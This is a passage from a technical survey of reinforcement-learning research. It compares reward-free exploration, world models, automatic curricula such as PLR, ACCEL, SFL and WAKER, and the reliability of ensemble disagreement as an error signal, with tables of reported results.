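This might explain a surprising result from Khanzada and Kwon's tests of the exploration policies before fine-tuning, without any task policy. The disagreement explorer completed 75.7% of its drives in the training town and 73.2% in the new one, although nothing had rewarded it for following a road. The completion rate fell from 68.6% to 55.8% for RND and from 62.6% to 48.6% for ICM. Khanzada and Kwon see this as evidence that disagreement builds a more transferable model.

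The disagreement agent may also have driven more carefully because of how its reward is calculated, rather than because it understood roads better. Disagreement is a variance, so it cannot be negative, and continuing an episode never lowers its total reward. For RND and ICM, Khanzada and Kwon subtract a running average from the signal. Those rewards hover around zero and are often negative, so ending an episode with a crash loses little reward on average and sometimes leaves the total higher. RND's later results fit this explanation. It was 17 points behind disagreement in the new town as an explorer, but slightly ahead at lane following once it had a task reward.

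The signal may not work this way. DreamerV3 normally discounts imagined rewards by the predicted chance that the episode continues, but Khanzada and Kwon's formula for the exploration policy omits that factor. If their code omits it too, the incentive to survive would be weaker.

Ending episodes at the first lane crossing would still shape the data. The simulator then moves the car to a new starting point, so the stored experience consists almost entirely of lawful driving. This helps with the tested tasks but leaves the model with almost no experience of recovering from mistakes, which a car in an unfamiliar town might need to do.

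The simplest test would repeat the exploration phase with episodes that end only at the time limit. The car would then have to back out of a collision or return to its lane, which might require a reverse gear and a brake. Until someone runs this test, InDRiVE's pretraining is best described as using information about the task but no explicit reward.

The other comparisons have this problem to different degrees. Keller and colleagues' agents also learn to predict episode endings during exploration. In Craftax, a character's death ends the episode, so a curious agent has some reason to stay alive, which helps it collect achievements. Episode endings give no such guidance in the control tasks, where episodes run to a time limit, which Keller and colleagues distinguish from a true ending. WAKER's walker likewise gets its full 1,000 steps however often it falls. The control tasks, which provide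 the strongest evidence for zero-shot reuse, are therefore the least affected by this problem.

### Broad data and target data for robot arms

The practical choice of training data for a robot arm's world model is often between recordings of many other activities and recordings of the task at hand. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, compare the two using a world model of 1.3 billion parameters that generates video of what the camera will see after each of the robot's actions. The policy, a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements, is first trained on one demonstration of each new task and then trains in the world model. A separate vision-language model judges from the generated video whether the robot succeeded.

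Wang and colleagues trained the broad model on 90 simulated tasks and tested it on 40 others, in four groups. They then added increasing amounts of data from the new tasks. They compared it with WoVR, a larger model trained only on data from the new tasks, and with practice in the real simulator with true rewards. The counts in the table include all recordings from each group of new tasks, including the ten demonstrations.

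| Where the policy practised | Recordings from the new tasks | Average success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (demonstrations only) | 10 | 43.4 |
| Broad world model | 10 | 52.3 |
| Broad model with the ten demonstrations added | 10 | 57.1 |
| Broad model with 500 new recordings added | 510 | 66.0 |
| WoVR, new tasks only | 2,510 | 60.9 |
| Real simulator, short run | 522 | 47.9 |
| Real simulator, long run | 2,570 | 58.8 |

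Broad data alone gave better results than a short run of ordinary practice in the simulator, but not better than the model built for the new tasks. Adding a modest amount of target data after the broad data gave the best results, with a fifth of WoVR's recordings. The rows that share the broad model provide the cleanest evidence because only the added data changes. WoVR also differs in size and design, so its lower score cannot be attributed to its data alone.

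The average does not show that the broad model failed on one group of tasks, which involved objects it had never seen. Practice in the model raised success on these tasks only from 46.4% to 47.2%. With 500 new recordings, success reached 79.8%. On a group of long tasks, whose scenes resembled the original 90, the broad model did much better than WoVR, with 35.8% against 24.0%. The variety of the training environments limited what the model could be used for, which is a reason to choose them carefully.

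Wang and colleagues call the broad data "task-free", but it would not count as reward-free in this report's sense. They trained a policy on expert demonstrations of the 90 tasks, then added random noise to its actions and recorded the results. The data therefore contains a lot of purposeful grasping and placing, which an agent guided only by disagreement might take a very long time to discover.

In an experiment on a physical arm, a person operated the arm for about four hours without any set task. A world model already trained on large collections of robot recordings was then fine-tuned on this play data. After three demonstrations per task, practice in the model raised the number of successes on four new tasks from 60 to 86 out of 120 attempts. The operator's curiosity guided the exploration, and the experiment had no task-specific world model for comparison. The result therefore supports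 reusing a world model across tasks and table layouts, but it doesn't show that reward-free data is better.

### Many rewards instead of none

A reward-driven world model can learn many tasks. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks, each with a written instruction and demonstrations. Their world model, Newt, first learns from the demonstrations and then practises all the tasks together, using their rewards. Hansen and colleagues report that it adapts quickly to unseen tasks, which is also the aim of reward-free pretraining.

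In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two agents, Newt and MR.Q, on 200 tasks for 10 million steps in total, or about 50,000 per task. They then gave each agent 200,000 steps on each of 28 new tasks. Newt's normalised score rose from 0.09 to 0.55, and MR.Q's rose from 0.13 to 0.62. Pretraining therefore gave little immediate competence, and most of the final performance came from practice on the new task.

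Those low starting scores are not comparable with the near-perfect zero-shot results of Keller and colleagues. Both procedures are called "zero-shot", but Keller and colleagues' agents get far more information about the new task. They receive the reward function and train a new policy on it in imagination before their first test, while the multitask agents start with only a written description.

MR.Q's success raises a more basic doubt about world models. MR.Q learns to predict the next latent state and the reward, but it never trains on imagined sequences or plans with its predictions. It uses prediction only to give the policy a better internal description of the situation. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that much of the progress in learning many tasks at once comes from learning such descriptions rather than from planning with a model.

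Newt is a somewhat weak baseline for this argument. Earlier work gave agents on this benchmark 100 million steps, ten times as many as in the main comparison. On the full set of 200 tasks, the two agents ended with similar scores, so Newt may just learn slowly at first. An even simpler agent, without any learned predictions, matched or beat Newt in all four task groups where the three were compared.

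The argument also depends on having rewards during pretraining. MR.Q does not need imagination because it trains on real tasks from the beginning. A reward-free agent has no task to train on until it is given a reward, and imagination is then its only way to learn a policy from old data without taking more steps in the environment.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison with an agent that explores without rewards for the same 10 million steps and is then evaluated on the same 28 tests, so the choice between many rewards and none rests on indirect evidence. Multitask training might do better, because 200 rewards push an agent towards useful behaviour that an agent driven by curiosity may never find. Reward-free training might do better on tasks unlike any of the 200.

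### Models that keep only what the task needs

Reward can also determine what information the model retains. MIST-WM, from Feng and colleagues, adds a filter to DreamerV3's latent state. The filter is trained to keep values that together predict the reward, with a penalty for each value kept. The policy receives only these values. This applies the idea behind value equivalence to the policy's input, although the full latent state still has to reconstruct the image.

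MIST-WM explores without following the task reward. It learns a set of distinct skills and favours those that expose hidden differences, such as lifting two cubes to find out which is heavier. The method thus combines reward-free exploration with a reward-driven choice of what to keep and the partly reward-based curriculum described earlier.

On single tasks, MIST-WM learned faster than DreamerV3 in robot manipulation and in locomotion. It most clearly underperformed TD-MPC2, another model-based agent, on a hard reaching task. After practising unlocking a door, opening a drawer, closing a faucet and pulling a handle, MIST-WM learned new combinations of these actions and objects, opening a door and closing a drawer, better than the competing agents did. These are again gains in speed and reuse, because the agent still practised the new tasks before the tests.

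The experiments that change one part of MIST-WM at a time are more informative for this question. Removing the filter hurt performance most on new tasks, so discarding irrelevant detail helped transfer. Replacing the exploration method with random actions gave the worst results. METRA, which learns varied skills without rewards, was usually the best substitute, but a curiosity-based method sometimes did better on new tasks, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its broader coverage.

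The filter's benefit depends on how closely the new tasks resemble the old ones. In a block-stacking test, the filtered state closely tracked the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper. It did not capture the size of the cubes, which never changed, or whether the gripper was open. For a later task with cubes of different sizes, the agent would have to collect new data to learn about size. Feng and colleagues also arranged the environments by hand to include the relevant differences, for example by placing two cubes of unequal weight on the table.

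## Tests of curricula that do use rewards

Most automatic curricula use the task reward to score environments, so they can estimate how far the agent falls short at the task, which WAKER cannot do. This helps only if the estimates are good and choosing environments by score works better than a simpler method, such as starting with easy environments. The agents in these studies train for a known task from the start, and only one learns inside a world model.

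### How four methods score an environment

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced PAIRED, which estimates regret by comparing two agents. The protagonist is the agent the user wants to train, and the antagonist is a second agent that practises on the same levels. (A level is one particular environment, such as a maze with a fixed layout.) A third network generates the levels and earns

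score = best antagonist return − average protagonist return

If the antagonist reaches the goal at least once and the protagonist reaches it in a quarter of its attempts, the score is 0.75. If the maze has no route to the goal, both agents and the generator get 0, so the generator gains nothing from building impossible mazes. But the score is also 0 for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet, where the true regret is as high as it can be. Luck also distorts the score. If two equally good agents each succeed half the time, the antagonist's best result over four attempts is almost always 1, so the score averages about 0.44.

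Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) needs only one agent. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, keep a buffer of randomly generated levels and return to those where the critic, the network that predicts future reward, was most wrong. (Jiang later co-wrote the WAKER paper.) At each step, the critic's error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

where rₜ is the reward, V is the critic's prediction and oₜ is what the agent observes. A positive δₜ means that the step turned out better than the critic expected. PLR adds up the errors from each step onwards, with later ones counting for less:

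Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The original score is the average size of Aₜ, whatever its sign. Later versions use the *positive value error*, which counts only the pleasant surprises:

positive value error = average over t of max(Aₜ, 0)

PLR then ranks the levels by score and favours the top ranks, but it reserves some replays for levels it has not visited recently. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports one setting for a set of video games in which the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the weight of the first, and 30% of replays are chosen by time since the last visit. About 70% of replays therefore go to the top-ranked level until its score changes. PLR needed both parts, since using only scores or only time since the last visit did considerably worse than drawing levels at random. Scores go out of date because PLR can update them only by playing the level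 again. WAKER needs such a reserve less because it refreshes its estimates from stored data.

ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), extends PLR by making small edits to the levels it has just replayed. It scores the edited levels and keeps those with high scores. ACCEL usually starts from very simple levels, so complexity builds up over many edits.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL), from *No Regrets*, does without a critic's estimate. It plays each of 5,000 random levels several times, measures the agent's success rate p, and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest *learnability*:

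learnability = p(1 − p)

The score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, is 0 for levels the agent always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Half of each training batch comes from the selected levels and half from new random ones.

Regret, learnability and world model error can rank the same terrains very differently, as in this invented example. The agent has to walk across each terrain and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds.

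| Terrain | Best possible success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret | Learnability | World model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep rock | 90% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Rolling hills | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Loose gravel | 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.6 |

A curriculum based on regret selects the steep rock, where the agent has most to gain. One based on learnability selects the hills, because the agent succeeds there often enough to learn from its successes. One based on model error selects the gravel, which the agent crosses easily although its model predicts the sliding stones badly. More practice on gravel is mostly wasted if walking is the only task, but gravel may be where the model most needs data if the agent later has to run.

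### Bad estimates of regret

By 2024, PLR and ACCEL were well regarded because researchers assumed that their scores approximate regret. Rutherford and colleagues tested this assumption in *No Regrets* with a simulated wheeled robot that must reach a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across a PLR-trained agent's success rates from 0% to 100%, and compared the usual scores with the agent's success rate on each level.

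One common score, the best return so far minus the critic's prediction, did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with success rate. Positive value error correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered also got high priority. As a result, the agent spent much of its training on levels where it had little left to learn.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is the cause, because it observes too little of the level to predict the return well. To see how this could happen in a simplified case, suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, nothing is discounted (γ = λ = 1), and the critic predicts the same value V throughout an episode. A success then produces an error of 1 − V and a failure counts as 0, so the positive value error averages p(1 − V), where p is the success rate. An accurate critic predicts V =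 p, which makes the score equal to learnability. A critic that cannot distinguish levels might predict 0.5 for all of them, which makes the score p/2.

| Success rate | Score with an accurate critic | Score with a critic that always predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.45 |

With the poor critic, the score favours exactly the levels that the agent can already solve.

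SFL did better than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation on each method's own worst levels, although all four methods had similar average success on the single-robot task. When four robots had to navigate at once, PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomisation. An oracle that scored levels by 1 − p, where p is the success rate, roughly matched SFL on the single-robot task when it used only levels known to be solvable. This suggests that regret is a reasonable target and that the problem was how it was estimated. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same oracle did badly, because impossible levels have a success rate of 0 and so get the highest score.

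SFL requires a task with a clear success or failure and little randomness. A level decided by a coin toss would stay at p = 0.5 and keep the maximum score, even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

### Where minimax regret stalls

Even exact regret can be a poor guide to training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, one with the goal on the left and the other with it on the right. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the wrong arm. The agent can only guess, so its average reward is 0, its regret is 1 on each maze, and training cannot lower that regret. In ordinary mazes, the reward is at most 0.9, and so is the regret. A curriculum that always picks the maze with the highest regret will therefore alternate between the two T-mazes and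 never teach the agent to solve an ordinary one.

The resulting policy still satisfies minimax regret, since no policy can reduce the largest regret below 1. Minimax regret does not distinguish a policy that performs very poorly in ordinary mazes from one that solves them all, provided the first policy's regret in those mazes stays below the maximum.

Beukman and colleagues showed the effect in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. In others it can't, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large. Guessing in those levels loses about 9.7 on average, while the best possible result is a gain of 10, so regret is about 19.7. When the correct lever is visible, regret is at most 2. An agent trained using PLR with exact regret saw almost only levels where the correct lever was hidden, and it did badly even when the correct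 lever was visible.

Their remedy, ReMiDi, first runs the usual regret-based training. It then keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that the highest-regret levels can produce, sets aside the levels that look the same, and repeats this on the rest. In the lever game, the agent learned to pull the visible lever every time and did no worse on the hidden ones. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem and note that it has rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level and partly because poor regret estimates hide it.

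Ensemble disagreement should avoid this particular problem. An agent's regret in the T-mazes cannot fall because the goal's side stays random, but a world model's error can, and ensemble disagreement would fade after enough visits.

### Is it the curriculum or the easy start?

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) is the most thorough comparison to date, covering 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers define a terrain, including its slope and the height of its stairs, blocks and bumps. All the robots learned by the same method, without a world model, and a walk succeeded if the robot covered a set distance without falling. Each robot trained five times under each curriculum, with 300 million steps per run for one robot and a billion for the others.

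ACCEL starts from easy levels and plain domain randomisation does not, so a comparison between them cannot show whether ACCEL's scores are doing the work. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore added two controls that score nothing. They first define a terrain's strength d, where θ is the full-strength terrain and θ_flat is level ground:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

The *easy* control draws random terrains and shrinks them to d = 0.1. The *mixed* control gives each terrain a random strength between 0 and 1. The benchmark also includes the terrain ladder, a standard method from robotics. Each group of 32 simulated robots keeps one random terrain, which gets a tenth stronger when at least half of them succeed and a tenth weaker when they fall far short of the distance they should have covered.

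The table shows success rates in per cent for two of the robots, the Unitree Go1 and Google's Barkour. "Gentle" terrain is random terrain at d = 0.25. "Held-out" terrain consists of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that no method trained on.

| Curriculum | Go1, gentle | Go1, held-out | Barkour, gentle | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full strength | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
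| Easy control | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Mixed control | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Terrain ladder | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| PLR | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| SFL | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

On gentle terrain, an easy start is enough to explain ACCEL's advantage over domain randomisation. On four of the five robots, the easy control scored higher than ACCEL or within a fraction of a point of it. The test favours the easy control, because terrain at d = 0.25 is not much harder than the terrain it trained on.

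On held-out terrain, the easy control scored below ACCEL on all five robots, so ACCEL's advantage there comes from something beyond easy levels, and much of it may be variety. Gilewicz and colleagues advise against pooling the robots, because the same terrain is much harder for some than for others. As a rough average, though, domain randomisation scores 27.1% on held-out terrain, the mixed control 34.9% and ACCEL 38.3%. The mixed control, which uses a fixed mixture of strengths with no scores and no buffer, therefore achieves about 70% of ACCEL's gain over domain randomisation.

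Domain randomisation was significantly worse than the best method on every robot, even on fresh full-strength terrain drawn exactly as in its own training. It had learned to walk, since it succeeded in 90.9% of flat-ground tests with Barkour. But the best method solved only 19% of full-strength terrains with the Go1, and no method solved more than 5% with Go2, Barkour or Spot. Training on the test distribution works poorly when most of the training levels are that hard.

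The clearest test of scoring is the comparison between PLR and domain randomisation, because both draw from the same full-strength terrains. On gentle terrain, PLR was significantly better on Go1 and Barkour but not on the other three robots. Scoring therefore helps in some cases, but on those two robots the easy control, which uses no scores, helped far more.

The benchmark also allows some comparisons between scores. SFL here is the PLR method with learnability as the score, and it averaged 36.4% on held-out terrain against 32.9% for PLR. Swapping learnability into a variant of ACCEL lowered held-out success on four of the five robots, so the advantage that learnability had in 2024 does not carry over reliably. (The benchmark's SFL is also only an approximation, since the original rebuilds its buffer from a large random pool.)

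A third score, learning progress, measures the rise in return since the last visit to a level and is the most similar to WAKER-R's. ACCEL with learning progress had the best result on gentle terrain with the Go1, 64.0%, but on held-out terrain it scored below ordinary ACCEL on every robot, with only 30.1% on Barkour. Its results were much like those of the easy control. This is consistent with the earlier concern that prioritizing progress neglects what is hard and slow to learn, although this score tracks progress in return, while WAKER-R's tracks progress in model error.

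No method was among the best on every robot and every set of terrains. The terrain ladder was among the best most often, in 13 of 20 cases, followed by ACCEL in 11, while domain randomisation never was. These counts are rough because they come from many significance tests that were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The Go1 and Barkour robots were still improving when training stopped. PLR and ACCEL also use a fifth to a quarter of their steps to score levels, and the robot does not learn from those steps.

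### Easy-to-hard paths without a regret score

In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) reach a compatible result in a different setting. Their method, PATH, follows many random paths from easy levels to hard ones. In a maze, each step along a path adds a few blocks, and the agent moves on once its average return passes a threshold. PATH has a second phase that favours levels with a high positive value error, but the maze experiments never reached it.

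On ten difficult hand-made mazes, PATH solved about 98%, while PLR and ACCEL solved around 80%. PATH's level order and simple mastery test worked better than the scores that PLR and ACCEL use.

In a second experiment, with a two-legged walker, scores became useful later in training. Liu and Chen switched from random paths to value error after 8,000 of 20,000 training updates and compared this with continuing on random paths. In their main example, which tests how the walker copes with gaps in the ground, random paths led to fast early progress and then a plateau, while the walker kept improving with value error. Using value error from the beginning was slower at first. A score may therefore be most useful once easy progress has run out, and short experiments could miss its benefit.

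### A curriculum inside a frozen world model

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied PLR to episodes generated by a world model. They recorded a million steps in each of seven games from Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. The recordings cover 200 levels per game and mix expert, average and random play. For each game, the team used these recordings to train a diffusion model, which produces the next image by gradually removing noise, and separate networks that predict rewards and the end of an episode. They then froze all of these models.

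Everything after that happens in imagination. A "level" is now a recorded starting image and the number of steps to imagine from it, between 5 and 22. Half the time, the method, IMAC, picks both at random. Otherwise it replays a pair from a buffer, favouring pairs with high positive value errors.

The curriculum in IMAC therefore trains only the policy, not the world model. It collects no new data, so it cannot correct the world model's wrong predictions or teach it about anything absent from the recordings. WAKER's choices, in contrast, determine what data the world model learns from. IMAC also uses the game's reward for its reward predictor and its scores. IMAC is evidence about how to use a finished world model, a step in which WAKER draws at random from its stored data.

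The agents then played levels that were in neither the recordings nor the imagined training. The table shows average returns over three runs.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random episodes | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
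| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

With random episodes, the world model was hardly better than the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings. Choosing the episodes raised returns by 16% to 41%, so nearly all of the advantage came from the curriculum. This is encouraging for a reward-free project, because episodes could be chosen the same way after any world model has been trained and a task is known.

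However, the experiment lacks a control for longer imagined episodes. In CoinRun, IMAC came to prefer longer episodes late in training, which Güzel and colleagues interpret as an emergent curriculum. But their score adds up errors over all the remaining steps, so it tends to be higher for longer episodes. If every step has the same positive error and γλ is 0.95, a 22-step episode scores about three times as high as a 5-step one. The formula cannot be the whole explanation, because the preference appeared only after about four million of five million steps. Still, some of the gain could come from longer imagination alone. A baseline that always imagines 22 steps would show how much, but the study's fixed-length baseline imagines 15.

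### Levels written by a language model

A language model can also invent environments that no list of parameters covers. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write levels for the survival game Craftax as short programs. The game's own engine runs these programs, so there is no learned world model, despite the word "Dreaming" in the title. Each program sets a goal and can change the map, the agent's starting equipment and some of the rules.

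The method, DiCode, builds new levels from old ones that the agent solves at least half the time and whose previous successors were all too hard. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability. The language model receives a description of the old level and the agent's success rates, then writes a harder or different version. For example, an early level might supply a workbench and extra materials, which its successor might remove. DiCode also uses learnability to decide which levels to replay. The agent's average success rate in training stayed near 50%.

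After two billion steps, DiCode scored 48.6 on new Craftax worlds. The next best agent, which trained without a curriculum, scored 41.6. PLR, SFL and domain randomisation over Craftax's random maps gave no improvement over ordinary training. Mitsides and colleagues point out that the random maps change only the layout, while the difficulty of Craftax lies in its long chains of skills. A curriculum can only help if the environments it chooses from differ in what makes the task difficult.

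When the language model got no information about the agent or earlier levels, the score fell to 41.1, so inventing levels was not enough without feedback on the agent's progress. When the model could set goals but not change the world, the score was 42.8. Picking old levels at random instead of by learnability lowered the average score much less, to 46.4, but success against one late opponent fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. As in Liu and Chen's walker experiment, careful selection mattered most for the hardest skills.

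### Controls that a reward-free curriculum needs

An easy start cannot explain WAKER-M's gains on the walker, because WAKER-M never favoured easy terrain. Its baseline, domain randomisation, was also fairer than the full-strength sampling in the quadruped benchmark. Domain randomisation on the walker already mixes low and high hills, much like the benchmark's mixed control, whereas sampling eight separate features at full strength puts something difficult in nearly every terrain.

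A curriculum that starts with easy terrain might beat WAKER-M, but nobody has tried it. The argument for starting easy is weaker without a reward, because a world model learns something from every fall, while a robot that always falls gets little guidance from its task reward. Still, the exploration policy has to learn to move, and gentle ground could help. A simple test would begin with low hills and raise the height limit on a fixed schedule, without using error estimates.

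The other control would test whether WAKER helps only by changing how often the agent visits each terrain, or also by changing when. One could record every setting that WAKER picks in a full run, shuffle the list, and train a new agent on it from scratch. If the new agent does as well as the original, only the mixture of terrains matters, and a fixed re-weighting would be enough once somebody knows the right weights. If it does worse, the timing matters too. The existing hand-made re-weighting cannot show whether timing matters, because its weights were a guess.

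The quadruped benchmark also shows a weakness in the usual measure of robustness. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 terrains and gets four attempts at each. The quarter of terrains with the worst results will average 19% success on those attempts, because they are the ones where the robot was unlucky. Gilewicz and colleagues instead pick the worst terrains from one set of attempts and score the robot on them using another set, which gives 49%. WAKER's CVaR comes from the ten lowest of 100 single runs, so it also mixes hard terrain with bad luck. This affects all the methods in that comparison, but a policy with more variable results will look less robust than it is. Running each policy twice on the same 100 terrains would fix this and take little extra computation.

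## Studies of how error-driven curricula and world models fail

WAKER and similar curricula are based on the assumption that more data will help in environments with high error estimates. An estimate can be too high because of noise, or too low because every network in the ensemble makes the same mistake. Even when the estimate is accurate, more data may not help if the world model represents its observations badly, and a task policy may still exploit the remaining errors.

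### Noise that no amount of data removes

A fair coin is the simplest case. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which always misses by 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many flips the model has seen. A network that has learned from n flips predicts the fraction that came up heads, and its expected squared error on the next flip is

0.25 + 0.25/n

If a network predicts a fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1, from the average of n earlier flips, its expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25/n. The 0.25 comes from chance, and more flips reduce only the 0.25/n. If several networks each learn from their own n flips, their disagreement, measured as the variance among their predictions, is also about 0.25/n. After 10,000 flips, disagreement has dropped to about 0.000025, while the squared error is still almost exactly 0.25.

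Researchers call the resulting failure the *noisy-TV problem*, after an imagined agent that stops exploring a maze to watch static on a television. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a small version of it, a grid of 900 cells that each show 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half shows the same pattern on every visit, while in the other half a new coin flip sets each pixel on every visit. The table shows the world model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps of exploration, averaged over five runs.

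| What the agent seeks | Error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| High prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar pixels (RND) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions (RND) | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel scores 7.07, so the model of the agent that sought high prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half of the grid. Random actions did well partly because the grid has no obstacles, so a wandering agent can easily reach that half.

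One-step learning progress, the drop in error after a single training update, did worse than random actions, probably in part because the update moves the model's prediction towards the latest flip. This lowers the error on that flip but doesn't help predict the next one.

Bhaskara and Wang's method trains a second network to predict how much error will remain after learning, and rewards the agent only for error above that level. The second network came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. Its estimate also includes error that the world model is too small to remove, so a curriculum that used the excess error as its score could stop returning to terrain the model cannot learn.

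Bhaskara and Wang did not test disagreement, because it needs several models, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) did. In its test, a car in a valley has an extra control that freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. An agent seeking disagreement covered 91% of the possible states without the noise and 61% with it. The coverage of an agent seeking prediction error in a learned feature space fell much further, from 91% to 13%. Disagreement therefore offers partial protection against noise, which makes sense because 0.25/n is still large when n is small.

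Under noise, the coverage of Hou and colleagues' own version of learning progress fell only from 77% to 67%. This version compares the model's current error with a second network's prediction of the previous model's average error. They prove that without this averaging, the reward can be negative even when the model has learned something. Under noise it beat disagreement by only six points, and its coverage varied by about 15 points between runs. WAKER-R also averages heavily, so the poor result for one-step progress is little evidence of how well WAKER-R works.

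None of these experiments involved choosing environments, and WAKER's test domains contain nothing like a noisy television. The Model-driven Adversarial Curriculum, which chooses environments by raw prediction error, has been tested only in worlds without randomness.

WAKER's normalisation could undo much of the protection against noise that disagreement gives. Suppose its buffer holds two terrains, one that the model has learned perfectly and one that contains a coin flip. Disagreement on the second terrain keeps shrinking but stays above zero, so the standardised errors remain at −1 and 1 however small the difference becomes. WAKER-M would spend about 80% of its episodes on the noisy terrain. WAKER-R would spend about 89% there, because only that terrain's error is still falling. A buffer with many terrains would spread the episodes more widely. Adding a small constant to the standard deviation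 that WAKER divides by should largely fix the problem, because tiny differences in error would then hardly affect which terrain it samples.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

WAKER's ten networks learn from the same data and take the same latent state as input, so they can make the same mistakes. If the encoder omits a patch of ice from the latent state, all ten may predict a firm foothold, and their disagreement will be low even though the error is high.

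Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well disagreement tracks error in a published world model of a four-legged robot. The model has five predictors that share 89% of their parameters. Over 100-step forecasts, their disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation), but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of the errors lay within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if the disagreement were the right size and the errors followed a bell curve. The disagreement was 6.6 times too small for one-step predictions and 31 times too small over 100 steps.

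Part of the growth arises because, in long forecasts, the software averages the five predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all five predictors, so none of them builds on its own errors. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the 4.6% rose to 33%. In models that Singh retrained, replacing the shared network with five separate ones raised the figure further, from 46% to 60%, though on only four test sequences.

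WAKER also compares one-step predictions along a single imagined sequence. The factor of 6.6 is therefore more relevant, because WAKER's regret bound adds up one-step errors. A constant factor would do no harm, since WAKER only compares settings with each other. But in the models that Singh retrained, the one-step factor was 2.6, not 6.6. If factors differed that much between terrains, a disagreement of 0.3 on steep ground could mean an error of 0.78, while 0.2 on gravel meant 1.32, and WAKER would favour the steep ground despite its smaller error. Singh's data cover one robot on flat ground, so they show that disagreement can find the bad moments in a walk, but not that it can rank terrains.

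The ranking can also fail on unfamiliar data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared the disagreement among five models of the simulated cheetah with their actual errors. The rank correlation was 0.68 in situations that a task policy produces, but only 0.03 in situations that random actions produce. This is a serious problem for a curriculum, because good estimates matter most where training data is scarce. Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This ranked errors slightly better in the five original models but slightly worse in two other types of model, so plain disagreement remains the better default.

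Low disagreement can hide prediction errors in Dreamer-type models. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained such models on four control tasks, including running with the walker, and ran them for 50 imagined steps from familiar and unfamiliar states. From the unfamiliar states, disagreement started high and soon fell to the familiar level, while the predicted body positions kept moving away from the real ones. They suggest that the latent state drifts back to familiar regions. For example, a walker that should be falling over might resume a normal stride in the imagined steps.

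The fall in disagreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for having the highest disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones anyway. This problem does not affect the familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout although the error kept growing.

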